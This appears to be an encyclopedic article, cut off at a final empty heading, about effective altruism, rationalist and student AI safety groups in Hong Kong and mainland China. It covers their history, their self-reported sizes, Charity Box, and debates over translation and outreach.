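# Effective altruism, rationalist and student AI safety groups in China

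## What the groups are and which ones have existed

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good for others. Since the mid-2010s, small groups of students and young professionals in Hong Kong and mainland China have taken it up. Many of them are also interested in the study of clear thinking, which is the focus of the rationalist community, and in AI safety, meaning work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control. There are few groups, and at least one lasted only a year. Nearly everything publicly known about them comes from their own organisers, in forum posts, application forms and grant requests, so most of the numbers are self-reported. "Mainland China" means the People's Republic without Hong Kong and Macau, which have their own legal systems.

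### Where the three interests meet

Effective altruism grew up mainly in Britain and the United States. *History of effective altruism*, a reference article on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, traces it back to philosophers such as Peter Singer. He argued in 1972 that people have the same duty to save distant strangers by donating as to save a child drowning in a pond, even if the rescue ruins a good suit. In 2007 a few people in finance set up GiveWell, a charity evaluator, because they could not find good data on where to give. Giving What We Can, whose members commit a substantial part of their income to charity, opened in 2009, and 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice, opened in 2011. These last two wanted to register as one charity so that they could pay staff. A vote among seventeen people chose the name "Centre for Effective Altruism", and "effective altruism"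 then became the name for the whole movement.

The rationalist community formed around group blogs in the 2000s, first Overcoming Bias and then LessWrong. Many of its members also read Astral Codex Ten, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. Rationalists worried early on that a very capable AI might pursue goals nobody intended. Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

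Effective altruists came to the same worry differently. They compare causes by asking how much good an extra donation or career would do in each. By that measure, preventing human extinction outweighs almost anything else, because extinction would also prevent all future lives. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) led many of them to focus on AI as something that might cause it. The shift was gradual. In the movement's first survey, in 2014, 71 per cent of respondents supported work on global poverty. In the 2019 survey, 22 per cent said that since joining they had changed their priority to the long-term future or to existential risks, which threaten human extinction or something close to it. By 2022 such causes received about a third of the movement's money. One estimate, also recorded on the EA Forum, put the movement at between 4,700 and 10,000 people worldwide in 2019, so a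 Chinese group with a dozen members should be judged against that small total.

### What a group does

A university group's main activity is a reading course, which the groups call a fellowship, though it comes with no post or salary. Students apply, read a set of texts each week for five to ten weeks, and discuss them in a small group with a facilitator, usually another student. Harvard College Effective Altruism established one of the models, the Arete Fellowship, to teach students how to do good more effectively and to think critically about their career ambitions. Other campuses use the same name. Columbia EA (2025) advertised its Arete Fellowship as an eight-week discussion programme on ideas such as cause prioritisation, which means choosing which problem to work on before choosing how to work on it.

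AI safety groups use the same format with different readings. A common syllabus, AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Fundamentals, is based on a version that the researcher Richard Ngo wrote in January 2021. Four to six participants and one facilitator meet for an hour and a half each week, after about two and a half hours of reading and exercises. The course begins with an introduction to machine learning, then covers the case for existential risk, methods for supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check, and careers. The facilitator has a guide and needs to know little beyond the readings.

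A student can run a course with a room, a syllabus and an application form, and the Centre for Effective Altruism has money to pay for snacks and books. The course becomes field-building (recruiting, teaching and connecting people so that a research field grows) when people who finish it go on to EA Global, the movement's main conference, or to the smaller regional EAGx conferences. There they meet researchers and funders and hear of grants and longer training programmes, and some find jobs. A group that uses the name of effective altruism and has ties to the central organisations is a chapter. The format's weakness is that a group started by one student can end when that student leaves.

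### Hong Kong

The oldest organised group on the public record is in Hong Kong. According to EA Hong Kong's own history, Brian Tse came across effective altruism while on exchange at Harvard and formed a core team with six friends in 2015. A year later the team held EAGxHK, the first EAGx conference in Asia. The members were university students and working people, including locals, mainlanders and expatriates, and locals were a minority for a long time.

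There was little activity on campuses. A list of chapters on the same site, apparently from about 2022 judging by its contents, gives contacts at the University of Hong Kong, the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and City University. It also includes an appeal for students at four other universities to come forward and start something. There were reading groups on Julia Galef's *The Scout Mindset*, about judging evidence honestly, and on *What We Owe the Future*, in which the philosopher Will MacAskill argues for the importance of future generations. Groups on AI safety and on China policy were still "coming soon".

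In November 2023, organisers from across the region surveyed their own groups in *State of the East and Southeast Asian EAcosystem* (Siddiqui, Lau and colleagues). The survey listed five core organisers for EA Hong Kong, two of them on part-time grants. Since 2020 the group had put 107 people through its introductory course, the Horizon Fellowship. It had more than 200 people on its Slack channel, and between 8 and 20 came to its fortnightly socials. Attendance at the socials is probably the best guide to how large the group was in practice. A separate team at the University of Hong Kong had formed in June 2023 and held dinners every two weeks. The university already had a contact on the earlier list, so its chapter seems to have started afresh at least once.

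Hong Kong had both effective altruism and AI safety activity in 2026. *EA Summit* (2026), the programme of a one-day meeting there on 7 March, lists sessions on philanthropy in Asia, global health, farmed animals and climate resilience. The invitation mentioned AI safety, but the agenda had no session on it. AI Safety Hong Kong announced its launch in *Webinar* (2026), posted on 8 April, and held its first reading group on 14 May. By the autumn, it reported in a funding application that 20 to 25 people attended each monthly reading group and that a student group was in preparation at the Chinese University of Hong Kong.

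### The mainland and the networks around it

Contact on the mainland began between organisations. In 2018 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, and Brian Tse published a careers article about China. According to a summary on Giving Compass, a site for donors, they wrote that the Open Philanthropy Project, a major funder of the movement, had recently supported several organisations working in China, and that people from many AI risk organisations had attended conferences there. These organisations struggled to find anyone who knew both effective altruism and China well. In 80,000 Hours' *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*, Todd recalls that his own thirteen years of history lessons at school did not include a single module on China.

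A loose network of specialists followed. Some time after the 2018 article, gpcn posted a short notice on the EA Forum, *Working on global priorities and outreach in China*, which described a growing number of people with careers of this kind. These people had helped get two books translated into Chinese: *Human Compatible*, in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues for a different way of building AI, and *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk.

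Tianxia (天下, "all under heaven") is a network for people interested in effective altruism and China. In 2023, a commenter on LessWrong described its forum as invitation-only and made up mostly of expatriates. The forum also had an application form, which required applicants to have about twenty hours' exposure to research on global priorities and existential risks. They also needed either moderately fluent Mandarin or a job in which China took up at least a fifth of their time. The China Global Priorities Group, which Siddiqui and colleagues list as "remote", had a similar audience. It ran discussions on China's role in world problems and looked for shortages of people and programmes.

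Concordia AI (安远AI, formerly Concordia Consulting) is a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety and governance, not a chapter or student society. Almost every account mentions it because there were so few other groups to name. The 2023 essay *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* called it the only significant AI safety group in the country. The writer, who writes as a Chinese scientist, also looked through the EA, rationalist and AI safety forums in China and reported that most people there were expatriates or lived outside the country, and that most posts were in English and repeated or translated Western ideas. This is one person's impression and isn't based on a count, but it agrees with the commenter's description of Tianxia.

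There are two detailed accounts of student activity on the mainland. In *Retrospective case study of community building landscape*, Arghya, a student, describes founding a fellowship at NYU Shanghai in September 2022 and running it for two semesters before pausing it. *Engaging international high school students in China into EA clubs*, a post from about August 2024, proposes clubs in the private schools that prepare Chinese teenagers for universities abroad. These students need activities to put on their applications, and the clubs were meant to steer them towards charities with better evidence behind them. The post reports encouragement from Charity Box, which it describes as an EA organisation operating in China. No club had yet opened under the plan, even as a trial, when the post was written.

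### Rationalist meetups

LessWrong readers met in Shanghai years before anyone ran a fellowship there. The notice *Shanghai Less Wrong meetup April 30th 2pm* invited them to a Starbucks near Zhongshan Park. A well-wisher in Hong Kong, who had gathered three readers there, believed the Shanghai meetup would be the second in Asia. It probably took place in 2011 or 2012, because when another organiser tried to revive the Shanghai meetups in February 2019, the last one they had seen was from around 2012.

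Most later gatherings were Astral Codex Ten meetups. Twice a year, Astral Codex Ten publishes a worldwide list of meetups that local readers volunteer to host. Its *Spring Meetups Everywhere 2024* (2024) listed one in Hong Kong and one in a small Shanghai pub on 21 April. The Shanghai host promised that the attendees would not all be expatriates. The Hong Kong meetups are the steadiest on record. In autumn 2023, four people accepted the host's invitation through LessWrong, and a year later Bolingbroke's *Hong Kong Hong Kong* (2024) gave the usual attendance as 12 to 15. Shenzhen had a meetup in spring 2026, where the host expected two languages but mainly English (*Shenzhen, China—ACX Spring Schelling 2026*, 2026). That season's worldwide list, Astral Codex Ten's *Meetups Everywhere Spring 2026* (2026), covered more than 180 cities.

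These are social afternoons with no syllabus and no need for a budget, so a single reader who is in a city for only a year can hold one. A notice probably means that somebody wanted to meet, but it is only weak evidence of a standing group.

### Why the public lists are a poor guide

The EA Forum's directory, *All Groups*, listed almost no Chinese groups as of 18 December 2025. Of its 221 entries, one was in Hong Kong, at the University of Hong Kong, and none was on the mainland. It had five entries for India and two for Iran. It listed groups at New York University's campuses in New York and Abu Dhabi but none at the university's Shanghai campus.

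The directory is not a reliable count of groups. It had no entry for Oxford or for Cambridge in England, though both have had active groups for years. It also lacked the national groups of Japan and South Korea that Siddiqui and colleagues had described two years earlier, and politics is unlikely to explain those gaps. The Hong Kong city group was missing too, although the same site hosts EA Hong Kong's page, *Effective Altruism Hong Kong*. The directory also listed one London college's society twice, under the college's old and new names.

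A newer list, published by Astral Codex Ten in the autumn of 2026, advertised 79 EA meetups at universities in 15 countries. One was scheduled for 26 September at Renmin University in Beijing and was open to students and non-students of any nationality. None was in Hong Kong, although student groups existed there. This list and the earlier one each lack something the other contains, and both depend on organisers sending in entries.

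Some mainland organisers have decided not to list their groups publicly. *EA Community Building Initiative in China*, on the charity fundraising website Manifund, is an appeal from an anonymous organisation that publishes its own Chinese writing on effective altruism and forms in-person communities from its readers. The organisation, which posts as ChineseEA Communities, removed most details of its work from the appeal. It says that organisations native to China do better without explicit links to foreign platforms, because of how such links look at home. Arghya's fellowship kept explicit EA vocabulary out of its advertising. Siddiqui and colleagues left some projects and contributors out of their survey because those people preferred not to be public, but did not say which country they were in. The directory therefore shows only that no mainland group had a public entry there in December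 2025. If the anonymous organisation's account of itself is true, at least one had been working without an entry.

Neither the directory nor the autumn 2026 list has an entry for Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong or Zhejiang University, where one would most expect an AI safety society. Such societies may still exist, because both lists are in English, and a society that recruits in Chinese, through WeChat and its own department, could run for years without appearing in either.

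Counting professors' laboratories as student groups would make the groups look larger than they are, and Siddiqui and colleagues list the two separately for Hong Kong. Under academia they include a laboratory on AI and humanity at the University of Hong Kong, a centre on global catastrophic risk at Lingnan University, and a master's degree in AI, ethics and society that opened in September 2023 with around 90 students. That is several times as many people as came to an EA Hong Kong social, but these students enrolled for a degree and may never have heard of effective altruism. The same may be true of a doctoral student who works on alignment under a mainland professor.

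All this makes the groups very hard for a newcomer to find. One student living in Shanghai had followed effective altruism for two years before looking for a local group and finding that the public lists had none in China. In a post on the EA Forum, the student called this concerning because China mattered greatly for AI risk and carbon emissions, its charities had a corruption problem, and, the student believed, many of its citizens and teachers would support the cause if they knew of it. The student proposed a national group that would recruit members first, then teach introductory courses in Chinese and translate the main texts, with a website and a formal structure. The student had one or two contacts among effective altruists in China, who did not seem very available, and asked for a co-organiser with more experience and better connections. One person offered to continue the discussion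 by private message, and another advised keeping the group as independent of the global organisation as possible.

In *Question about contacting EAs in China*, another Forum user asked for a web page listing China's active chapters and their contact details. Someone replied that it is best to approach people there through connections, and named the person to ask. The name has since been removed from the thread for privacy reasons.

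## Quiet personal contact or a home-grown Chinese movement

The advice to approach people in China through connections is part of an older argument about translation. In a 2018 essay, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours warned effective altruists against rushing to translate their ideas into other languages. The essay was about languages in general, but people planning work in China have tended to read it as advice about Chinese. Some cite it to justify their work, and others blame it for how little has happened.

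### The case for going slowly

80,000 Hours makes the same case for China in its career review, starting with its own mistakes. Many people still think the organisation mainly promotes "earning to give" (taking a well-paid job to donate much of the pay), although it has said many times that this is usually not the best option. It blames such confusion on its early outreach in Britain and the United States. Old articles stay online and first impressions are hard to change, so a bad message can undermine years of later work, a problem 80,000 Hours calls "lock-in".

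The stakes are higher in China because of censorship and because the government is often wary of independent groups that try to bring about change from below. If the authorities blacklist an organisation, it has almost no way to recover. Waiting may be right even if a ban is unlikely, because a ban could end growth entirely and waiting would only delay it by some years. But this holds only if somebody uses the time to find out what would work.

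The first translations suggest there was much to learn. Early translators rendered "effective altruism" word for word as 有效利他主义. 80,000 Hours thought this sounded obviously foreign and like a political ideology, since it ends in 主义, the "-ism" of Marxism. The word for altruism also implied a good deal of self-sacrifice, an objection that other writers have since taken much further. One candidate for "existential risk", 生存危机, differs by one character from 生化危机, the Chinese title of the *Resident Evil* video games.

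The content was a poor fit too. Much of the English material is about giving to charities in Africa, but few people in China donate abroad, and Chinese law forbids foreign non-profits to raise money in the country. 80,000 Hours suggests that a Chinese writer might quote Mozi, who argued for equal concern for all people around 400 BCE, where an English writer would quote Peter Singer. In *Looking for co-organizers to start an EA awareness group*, the thread where the Shanghai student asked for help, someone writing in Chinese resolved to read Mozi for this reason. Another user objected, also in Chinese, that Mozi was really a political thinker and that Chinese philosophy had no idea quite like effective altruism.

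80,000 Hours therefore prefers a small number of strong connections with experts in China. It argues that knowledge of the country is scarce, not money. It wanted at least ten effective altruists who had each spent three years or more studying the relevant topics or living in China, and expected that finding them would take a network of over a hundred. People with a deep understanding of China would have to write the materials for any Chinese equivalent of effective altruism from scratch. 80,000 Hours doesn't favour mass outreach in the West either, because the media simplify the ideas too much.

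A reader who identified as a Chinese national living in the West broadly agreed with Todd, but raised two difficulties. The first is that it is hard to make ideas stick, even among friends, without something to read, so a small set of professionally translated texts might still be worth having, though the reader granted that the first recruits would probably be elite students and professionals who can manage the English. The second, more serious difficulty is that personal contact may be no safer than publishing, because the Chinese government watches foreign movements that recruit. About ten years earlier, missionary friends had told the reader that the police monitored their meetings closely and kept them under twenty people. This evidence is second-hand, old and about religion, and the reader did not claim that effective altruists would be treated the same way, but it does weaken the assumption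 that quiet contact is the low-risk choice.

Some people who shared the cautious view kept translating. In the notice reporting the Chinese editions of *Human Compatible* and *The Precipice*, gpcn still thought it wise to avoid broad outreach that loses detail as it spreads, but announced plans for more translations in the same paragraph. Books suit this position because they have room for qualifications, which is why 80,000 Hours recommends them over short pieces for a general audience.

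### The case for a Chinese version now

The other camp accepts most of the complaints about translation but concludes that people who know China well should start writing the materials themselves. Commenters on the EA Forum have pointed out that too much care can also do harm, because potential readers never hear of the ideas. Other people may also spread something similar in the meantime, and effective altruists would then have no say in the first impression they were trying to protect.

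A donor to the anonymous project on Manifund raised a deeper objection than impatience. The donor wrote that Todd's essay treats China as something to unlock with the right language, when it ought to be "a conversation to have", and that Chinese participants might even improve effective altruism's ideas. People who fear lock-in assume that a correct message exists and that a clumsy version would damage it. But if Chinese writers are free to change the message, a version that differs from the English one may be an improvement.

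Neither camp defends plain translation. *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, by a Chinese scientist, describes a "moonshot idea" from the forums there to translate the Harry Potter fan fiction of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, and begs readers never to do it.

The anonymous project, which adapts its articles for Chinese readers and recruits from among them, is the clearest attempt at a home-grown version. Its organisers say in their Manifund appeal that they hope to build a community of effective donors and train students and professionals. They asked for $70,000 and raised $3,934 in twenty donations, one of which, for $1,628, made up about two fifths of the total. In their final report, ChineseEA Communities wrote that since the appeal opened they had published a significant amount of Chinese material and held more than ten events, in person and online, typically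 with 50 people. They said they had spent all the Manifund money on salary and closed the request because donations had stopped.

If the attendance figure is right, this project's typical event drew more people than EA Hong Kong's socials did in 2023. However, some of the project's events were online, which made them easier to attend, and nobody outside the project has confirmed the figure. When a commenter asked how the project guarded against corruption, the organisers said they were quite transparent on their Chinese platforms but could not name those platforms without revealing who they were.

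They also say that most of their current money comes from wealthy individuals in China, and that several well-known funders of effective altruist groups supported them earlier. The claim about Chinese donors matters for the dispute because, if it is true, some rich people in China already find the adapted message worth paying for, and the project depends little on foreign money, which is one of the things most likely to attract official attention. The appeal doesn't give amounts, so "most" could mean most of a full budget or of a few small gifts.

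The organisers believe they reached Todd's advice independently, and they quote his line about "creating a local movement from scratch". Another passage from the essay, which a commenter quoted to the Shanghai student, recommends starting with a small number of people who have relevant expertise and reaching them person to person, not through mass media. The organisers are therefore half right, because publishing articles and recruiting from their readers follows the advice about content but not the advice about method. 80,000 Hours also said plainly that it thought efforts to build a broad community in China, as this project aims to do, were likely to be unhelpful.

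### Charity Box

Charity Box is easier to check because it works under its own name and a news magazine has reported on it. According to The Diplomat's *2024 Was a Dismal Year for Chinese Philanthropy* (2025), it is a Shanghai non-profit that opened in 2020 to promote giving among young Chinese people. In April 2024 it began asking them to donate at least 1 per cent of their income every month. It assesses charity projects with methods that GiveWell pioneered and passes the money to those it finds most transparent and effective. By December it had raised 325,752 yuan, about $45,000, from more than 400 monthly donors.

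Much of this matches the cautious camp's advice on content. The pledge is 1 per cent, compared with the 10 per cent that Giving What We Can asks for. The projects The Diplomat describes are all in China: 60,000 yuan for heart surgery for ten children, and 83,150 yuan for mental health care for 22 rural women. The appeal also addresses a local worry that charities steal. In 2024 a well-known children's foundation was involved in a donation fraud worth 10 million yuan, and Charity Box's chief executive, Li Zhilin, told The Diplomat that such scandals make it hard even for non-governmental organisations to raise money. Charity Box therefore gives its donors each child's surname, age and partly hidden identity number. Reza Hasmath, a political scientist who surveys Chinese donors, has found that people who distrust charities in general will still trust a particular one with a good record.

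Charity Box uses the methods that 80,000 Hours warned against. It appeals to the public and presents effectiveness as a matter of where to donate, an impression 80,000 Hours has spent years trying to correct in the West. If the idea caught on in this form, Chinese readers might well see effective altruism as a donation scheme. So far, Charity Box has only a few hundred donors, too few to have shaped how the country sees effective altruism.

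The later evidence is thinner. *Charity Box*, an undated promotional page by Thoughtworks, the technology company that rebuilt the donation app inside WeChat, reports more than 500 donors and about 420,000 yuan for the new version. These totals may overlap with the earlier ones, so they can't be added together. Giving What We Can's *Other effective giving organisations* lists Charity Box but notes that inclusion does not mean anyone has vetted the organisation's research.

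Tan (2025), in the interim report *Effective Giving in Asia*, credits Charity Box with "outsized success" in promoting the 1 per cent pledge, and treats this as the most important reason to think such work could succeed elsewhere in the region. He gives no figures for Charity Box, and he has an interest in the conclusion because he runs CEARCH, a research and grantmaking organisation that advises Asian donors and recommends funding this kind of work. Charity Box is still small. Moore (2026), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, counts about 24 organisations worldwide that each moved more than $1 million to effective charities in 2025, and names none from China. Charity Box's 2024 total would have to grow more than twentyfold to reach $1 million. But it found its donors in a bad year, when Tencent's 99 Giving Day, the country's largest online appeal, raised 71.7 per cent less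 than in 2023.

Growth also depends on official permission to raise funds. The Diplomat reported in early 2025 that at least a dozen charities had suspended their monthly donation programmes in the previous month because local officials had postponed or refused renewal of their fundraising credentials. It did not name Charity Box among them, and Li called the inspection campaign that had made officials stricter "a step in the right direction".

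### Clubs for students on their way abroad

The 2024 proposal for clubs in international high schools avoids the language problem by choosing students who already read English. Charity Box, which had been considering something similar, suggested the idea to the students who wrote the proposal. They reasoned that pupils at these schools want activities to put on university applications. The students estimated, from their own observations, that 80 per cent of wealthy families at such schools pay a private counsellor more than a million yuan over the high school years. Many pupils spend a few days teaching English in a village, which looks good on an application but, in the students' view, changes little for the villagers. A club could offer the same credential for more useful work. The students had also considered university clubs, but decided that the government scrutinises those more closely.

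The students based their fundraising estimate on the roughly 350,000 Chinese students who went abroad to study in 2020. They assumed that 100,000 of these came from international schools and that each one's parents would give 100 yuan, or about $14. That makes $1.4 million a year, which they estimated would save 250 lives. The total would be around $4 million if the clubs reached all three years of high school.

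The sum per family is modest, but the estimate assumes that every family pays. If one in a hundred gave, the first figure would fall to $14,000. The proposal needs 100,000 monthly donors. Charity Box, which had a working app and at least one or two paid staff, had found just over 400 in about eight months. The figure of 250 lives also implies a cost of $5,600 per life, which is roughly what GiveWell's recommended charities achieve in Africa, but those are foreign charities, which are not allowed to raise funds in China. The students admitted that fundraising was probably worth less than persuading someone to change career, but chose it because they thought their classmates would prefer something they could show to a university.

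The students cited Todd's essay and accepted that a badly presented club could set effective altruism back by years, but argued that the danger was smaller in schools where little needs translating and officials interfere less. They also worried that members would adopt whatever cause 80,000 Hours ranked first, so they planned sessions in which members would compare causes for themselves. Arghya, who had run the NYU Shanghai fellowship, replied that this was still a particularly risky way to do outreach in China.

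CEARCH's *Deep Report on Effective Giving in Asia* somewhat supports the students' choice of audience. It describes engaging East Asian students who go to university in Britain and the United States as a highly effective strategy. However, this supports meeting them after they arrive, which doesn't require a club in a Chinese school.

### Whether caution held anything back

The donor who objected to Todd's essay also wrote that community building in China seemed to have been "stymied by a single speculative, outdated" post. On the Forum thread where a user had asked for a list of Chinese chapters, another commenter claimed that Todd's caution had delayed most translation into Chinese for many years. The commenter noted that Todd had lived in China for almost a year and spoke basic conversational Chinese, and called him, apparently with some irony, "without doubt the most influential China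 expert in our community". Neither the donor nor the commenter named a project that the essay had stopped.

To show a delay, someone would need a dated plan and a sign that its organisers dropped it or a funder refused it because of this cautious argument. The closest recorded case is from NYU Shanghai. When the fellowship there was ending, some fellows wanted to carry on organising and were ready to run a group, but Arghya turned them away, advising them to reconsider. Arghya doubted that they could explain effective altruism without being misunderstood in a country where people have to be on their guard even at university, and added that on an ordinary campus they could have learned as they went.

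It is a small case, though, and caution was only one of the causes. The group had also failed to get the university's approval, and its organisers kept leaving for semesters at other campuses. Arghya doesn't say the advice came from Todd, although the account's reading list includes the 80,000 Hours career review.

The Shanghai student's thread is weaker evidence. Many readers voted the plan down, and a commenter guessed in Chinese that the essay was the reason. But Forum votes come without explanations, and readers may instead have been put off because a student who admitted to having only basic knowledge of the theory was proposing a national organisation. Another commenter was encouraging and thought that utilitarianism, the doctrine that the best act is the one that does the most good overall, might even be welcome in China, as long as nobody associated it with Western politics.

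Despite the warning, two books came out in Chinese, and the anonymous project and Charity Box both found donors. The career review that advised against outreach also mentioned a WeChat group of around 100 Chinese-speaking members and meetups in Beijing, Shanghai, Hong Kong and Taipei. There is no reliable later count to show how the meetups fared.

Tan judges the effective altruism communities of Taiwan, Japan and South Korea to be fairly small, and those of Singapore and Hong Kong to be fairly large for their populations. The first three have nothing like the mainland's censorship, so a movement in East Asia can be small for reasons that aren't specific to China. CEARCH points to other causes across the region, including a shortage of experienced people to run organisations. But Todd's warning also covered other languages, so we can't use Japan and South Korea to tell what would have happened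 without it. Singapore and Hong Kong, where many people can read the original material in English, did better. This may be because translation matters a great deal, in which case delaying it held the movement back, or only because both cities are rich and have many international universities.

German is the best example of the opposite choice. Effective altruists in Germany and Switzerland translated early, and Jonas Vollmer, who led the foundation responsible, later wrote that they had made several mistakes that were fairly easy to prevent. Years afterwards it was still hard to persuade people that effective altruism is about more than donating, and newspaper articles kept quoting Peter Singer's views on infanticide. Early impressions did get locked in, but the movement survived them. Effektiv Spenden, the fundraising organisation for the German-speaking countries, raised about $35 million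 in 2025 by Moore's figures. This doesn't prove that the early mistakes were harmless, because a fundraiser suffers least from the belief that the movement is all about donating. German officials were also unlikely to blacklist anyone over a clumsy translation.

On this evidence, the mainland probably lost a few willing organisers and perhaps some translations because of caution. The claim that caution set growth back by years is a guess. Those who favour caution have no Chinese disaster to cite either. 80,000 Hours takes its examples of lasting damage from Britain and the United States, and doesn't name an effective altruist group that the Chinese authorities have blacklisted. Funders could settle much of the question, since they know which Chinese projects they turned down after 2018 and what reasons they gave. Neither of the people who blame caution for the lost growth cites such a refusal.

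## The case for dropping the EA label and paying researchers

Lao Mein, the pseudonymous scientist who called Concordia China's only significant AI safety group, thinks AI safety would do better in the country without effective altruism. Both camps in the argument over translation, by contrast, want the movement to catch on there in some form. Lao Mein made his case in two LessWrong posts, *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* in April 2023 and *AI Safety in China* a month later. In the first, he mainly complained about Western readers who took new Chinese guidelines on AI as a sign that Beijing would agree to a disarmament treaty. He gave his ideas about building a research field at the end and worked out much of the reasoning in replies to commenters.

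### How the argument runs

Lao Mein starts from how people in China regard altruism. He had heard Chinese people describe an American's wish to go to college to change the world as "childishly naive and utterly impractical". When readers questioned this, he narrowed the claim. He wrote that changing the world seems quite possible to a scientist whose grandparents were peasant farmers and whose parents worked in industry, but that people look down on working for strangers for nothing. In his account, volunteering for extra work at the office earns respect and a reward, while volunteering at a charity shows that your time is worth nothing. He had lived in reasonable comfort on $12,000 a year and saw no reason to give money to people who lived better than that.

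In his experience, AI safety itself doesn't put people off. His colleagues found it interesting and told him they would consider changing jobs if a company paid a lot for such work, then went back to what they were doing. But few people were promoting AI safety in China. Most of them were effective altruists and many were expatriates, so a curious engineer would encounter it as part of a foreign moral movement. In the May post he called EA "a toxic brand in China". He also complained that EA organisations only want to hire people who will never work on AI capabilities (making AI more powerful), a condition he said Chinese researchers find repugnant.

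As evidence, he wrote that Chinese effective altruists had been field-building for more than five years, "and I see no field". In May 2023 he guessed that 10 to 20 people in China had jobs in AI safety, most of them expatriates and effective altruists, and that fewer than 10 people were working on technical alignment. He did not explain how he reached these estimates.

He proposes paying researchers well, preferably for work that other scientists can recognise, such as interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model. He thought $50,000 to $100,000 a year would be a high wage for someone with a PhD in the field, and that about $30,000 would hire a competent graduate. His gut feeling was that ten graduates doing technical work in Shanghai would do more to build the field than ten expatriates doing field-building in Beijing. At $30,000 each, the ten graduates would cost $300,000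 a year in wages. A large Western funder could easily afford that, but it is 76 times what the anonymous project on Manifund raised.

He expected political influence to follow. He said Chinese leaders listen to experts, to engineers they know and to the general mood among scientists, so a respected group of alignment researchers could change official opinion where foreign campaigners could not. He valued this influence more than any research the group might produce.

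Lao Mein hoped to get the kind of job he was arguing for. He wrote in May that he wanted to enter AI safety immediately and thought he would be more useful in China than in the United States. He had one semester of graduate study, a university had refused to admit him as a degree student, and he planned to take online courses before asking for funding.

### Do people in China distrust altruism?

A commenter who had not lived in China since 2015 knew many young people there who cared about equality, freedom and altruism, and thought the country too large and varied for Lao Mein's account to be the only true one. The magazine *Sanlian Life Week* (三联生活周刊) had recently interviewed the commenter about AI safety. The interview had more than 100,000 views on WeChat and only positive comments, and a few people got in touch about effective altruism or AI safety. The comments are weaker evidence than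 the views, because WeChat accounts can choose which comments to display. The interview's success is also consistent with Lao Mein's view that people are happy to hear about AI safety. The commenter's friends are better evidence against Lao Mein's account than the interview is, but like Lao Mein's colleagues, they are one person's acquaintances.

Another commenter expected Chinese people to be receptive to altruism because they grow up with praise for it. Schoolbooks and official media hold up Lei Feng, a soldier famous for selfless service, and educated people know the Confucian ideal of worrying about the world's troubles before anyone else. Lao Mein replied in a nearby exchange that parents and teachers regularly take children aside to remind them that it is all play-acting.

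Both could be right. Under the May post, a third commenter suggested that many Chinese families remember being duped by sophisticated people who claimed to be altruistic and morally superior. The commenter thought most people would have nothing against a genuinely altruistic person who claimed no status or authority for it. On this view, people distrust claims of altruism, and members of a movement with "altruism" in its name make that claim whenever they introduce it.

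In the April thread, readers also brought up news stories about strangers refusing to help. In 2011, 18 people passed a two-year-old who had been hit by two cars. In an anonymous poll afterwards, 71 per cent thought the passers-by had been afraid of getting into trouble. The article the readers quoted linked that fear to an accident in Nanjing in 2006. A man took an injured woman to hospital, and a court then made him pay her medical costs, reasoning that nobody would help a stranger unless they felt guilty. These stories are about fear of blame, and someone who walks past for that reason may still admire a person who stops.

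The evidence on giving also fits the narrower claim better than the broad one. Charity Box could hardly have found its 400 or so monthly donors if nearly everyone thought donating was naive, and Hasmath's surveys found trust in particular charities. But donors to a charity app are an unusual group, and neither finding shows how a Chinese engineer reacts to the words "effective altruism".

The Chinese commenters disagreed about what puts people off. One thought people would accept an argument for the survival of the species but reject the "strange part" of effective altruism, such as uploading minds to computers, minimising suffering or extending life. Lao Mein replied that mind uploading and life extension are far easier to sell than ending factory farming, because the altruism is what people find embarrassing. A less sympathetic reader complained that the post had almost no evidence and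 asked for links, for example to Chinese newspapers. Lao Mein said in the second thread that he was planning a detailed post on altruism in China "with a lot of citations", but that post, if published, is not easy to find.

### Whether rationality travels better

Lao Mein at first dismissed rationality as "extra baggage" too. By May he thought Chinese people accepted it more easily than effective altruism, but he still considered spreading it a poor way to promote AI safety. One commenter believed rationality could fit Chinese thinking very neatly if organisers kept topics such as forecasting and cognitive biases and cut much of the rest. The commenter called the Sequences, the essays on which LessWrong was built, "wildly inappropriate" in their current form. They withheld details for fear that rationality might spread without AI safety and waste the opportunity. Another reader listed Chinese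 philosophers who had valued reasoning, from Confucius to Xunzi, and credited GPT-4 for the list.

Some of the suggestions tend to support the charge of baggage. In a comment on the May post, one reader recommended that alignment researchers in China take up exercises for observing and adjusting their own thoughts, which would supposedly make them smarter within a day or an hour. The reader later warned that people should be careful with such techniques.

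The longest argument was over *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which Lao Mein had begged people not to translate. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's 122-chapter fan fiction, Harry investigates magic by the scientific method. Using it for recruitment had some basis, since a quarter of the 1,636 people who answered a 2013 survey of LessWrong readers had found the site through the book. Lao Mein called it "insanely cringe" in a Chinese context and said he could not explain why to an outsider. Others replied that plenty of English readers also find it embarrassing, and that it had recruited people anyway.

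One commenter argued that the book does little harm in the West, because people who enjoy long fan fiction overlap with the technical people AI safety wants, and the general public already thinks such people are odd. But if most Chinese computer scientists aren't fans of such fiction, the commenter reasoned, the book would attract few of them and put off many others. Nobody in the thread had figures on what Chinese computer scientists read.

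One commenter pointed out that a translation already existed and said it had good reviews and some discussion. A Chinese fan site for the book, under the title 哈利波特与理性之道, was online by January 2023. So the experiment Lao Mein feared had begun before he wrote. Nobody in the thread named any harm the translation had done, or anyone it had led into AI safety.

*Translations Into Other Languages*, a list kept by jaimeastorga2000, Althaus and colleagues and last updated in February 2023, has entries for French, German, Russian, Hebrew and several other languages, but none for Chinese, so it includes no Chinese edition of the Sequences. It also omits the Chinese Harry Potter site, so other translations may be missing too. Most Chinese translations that can be confirmed are about AI and existential risk: the two books gpcn mentioned, *Human Compatible* and *The Precipice*, and the *Alignment Newsletter*,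 a digest of research.

### Was there really no field?

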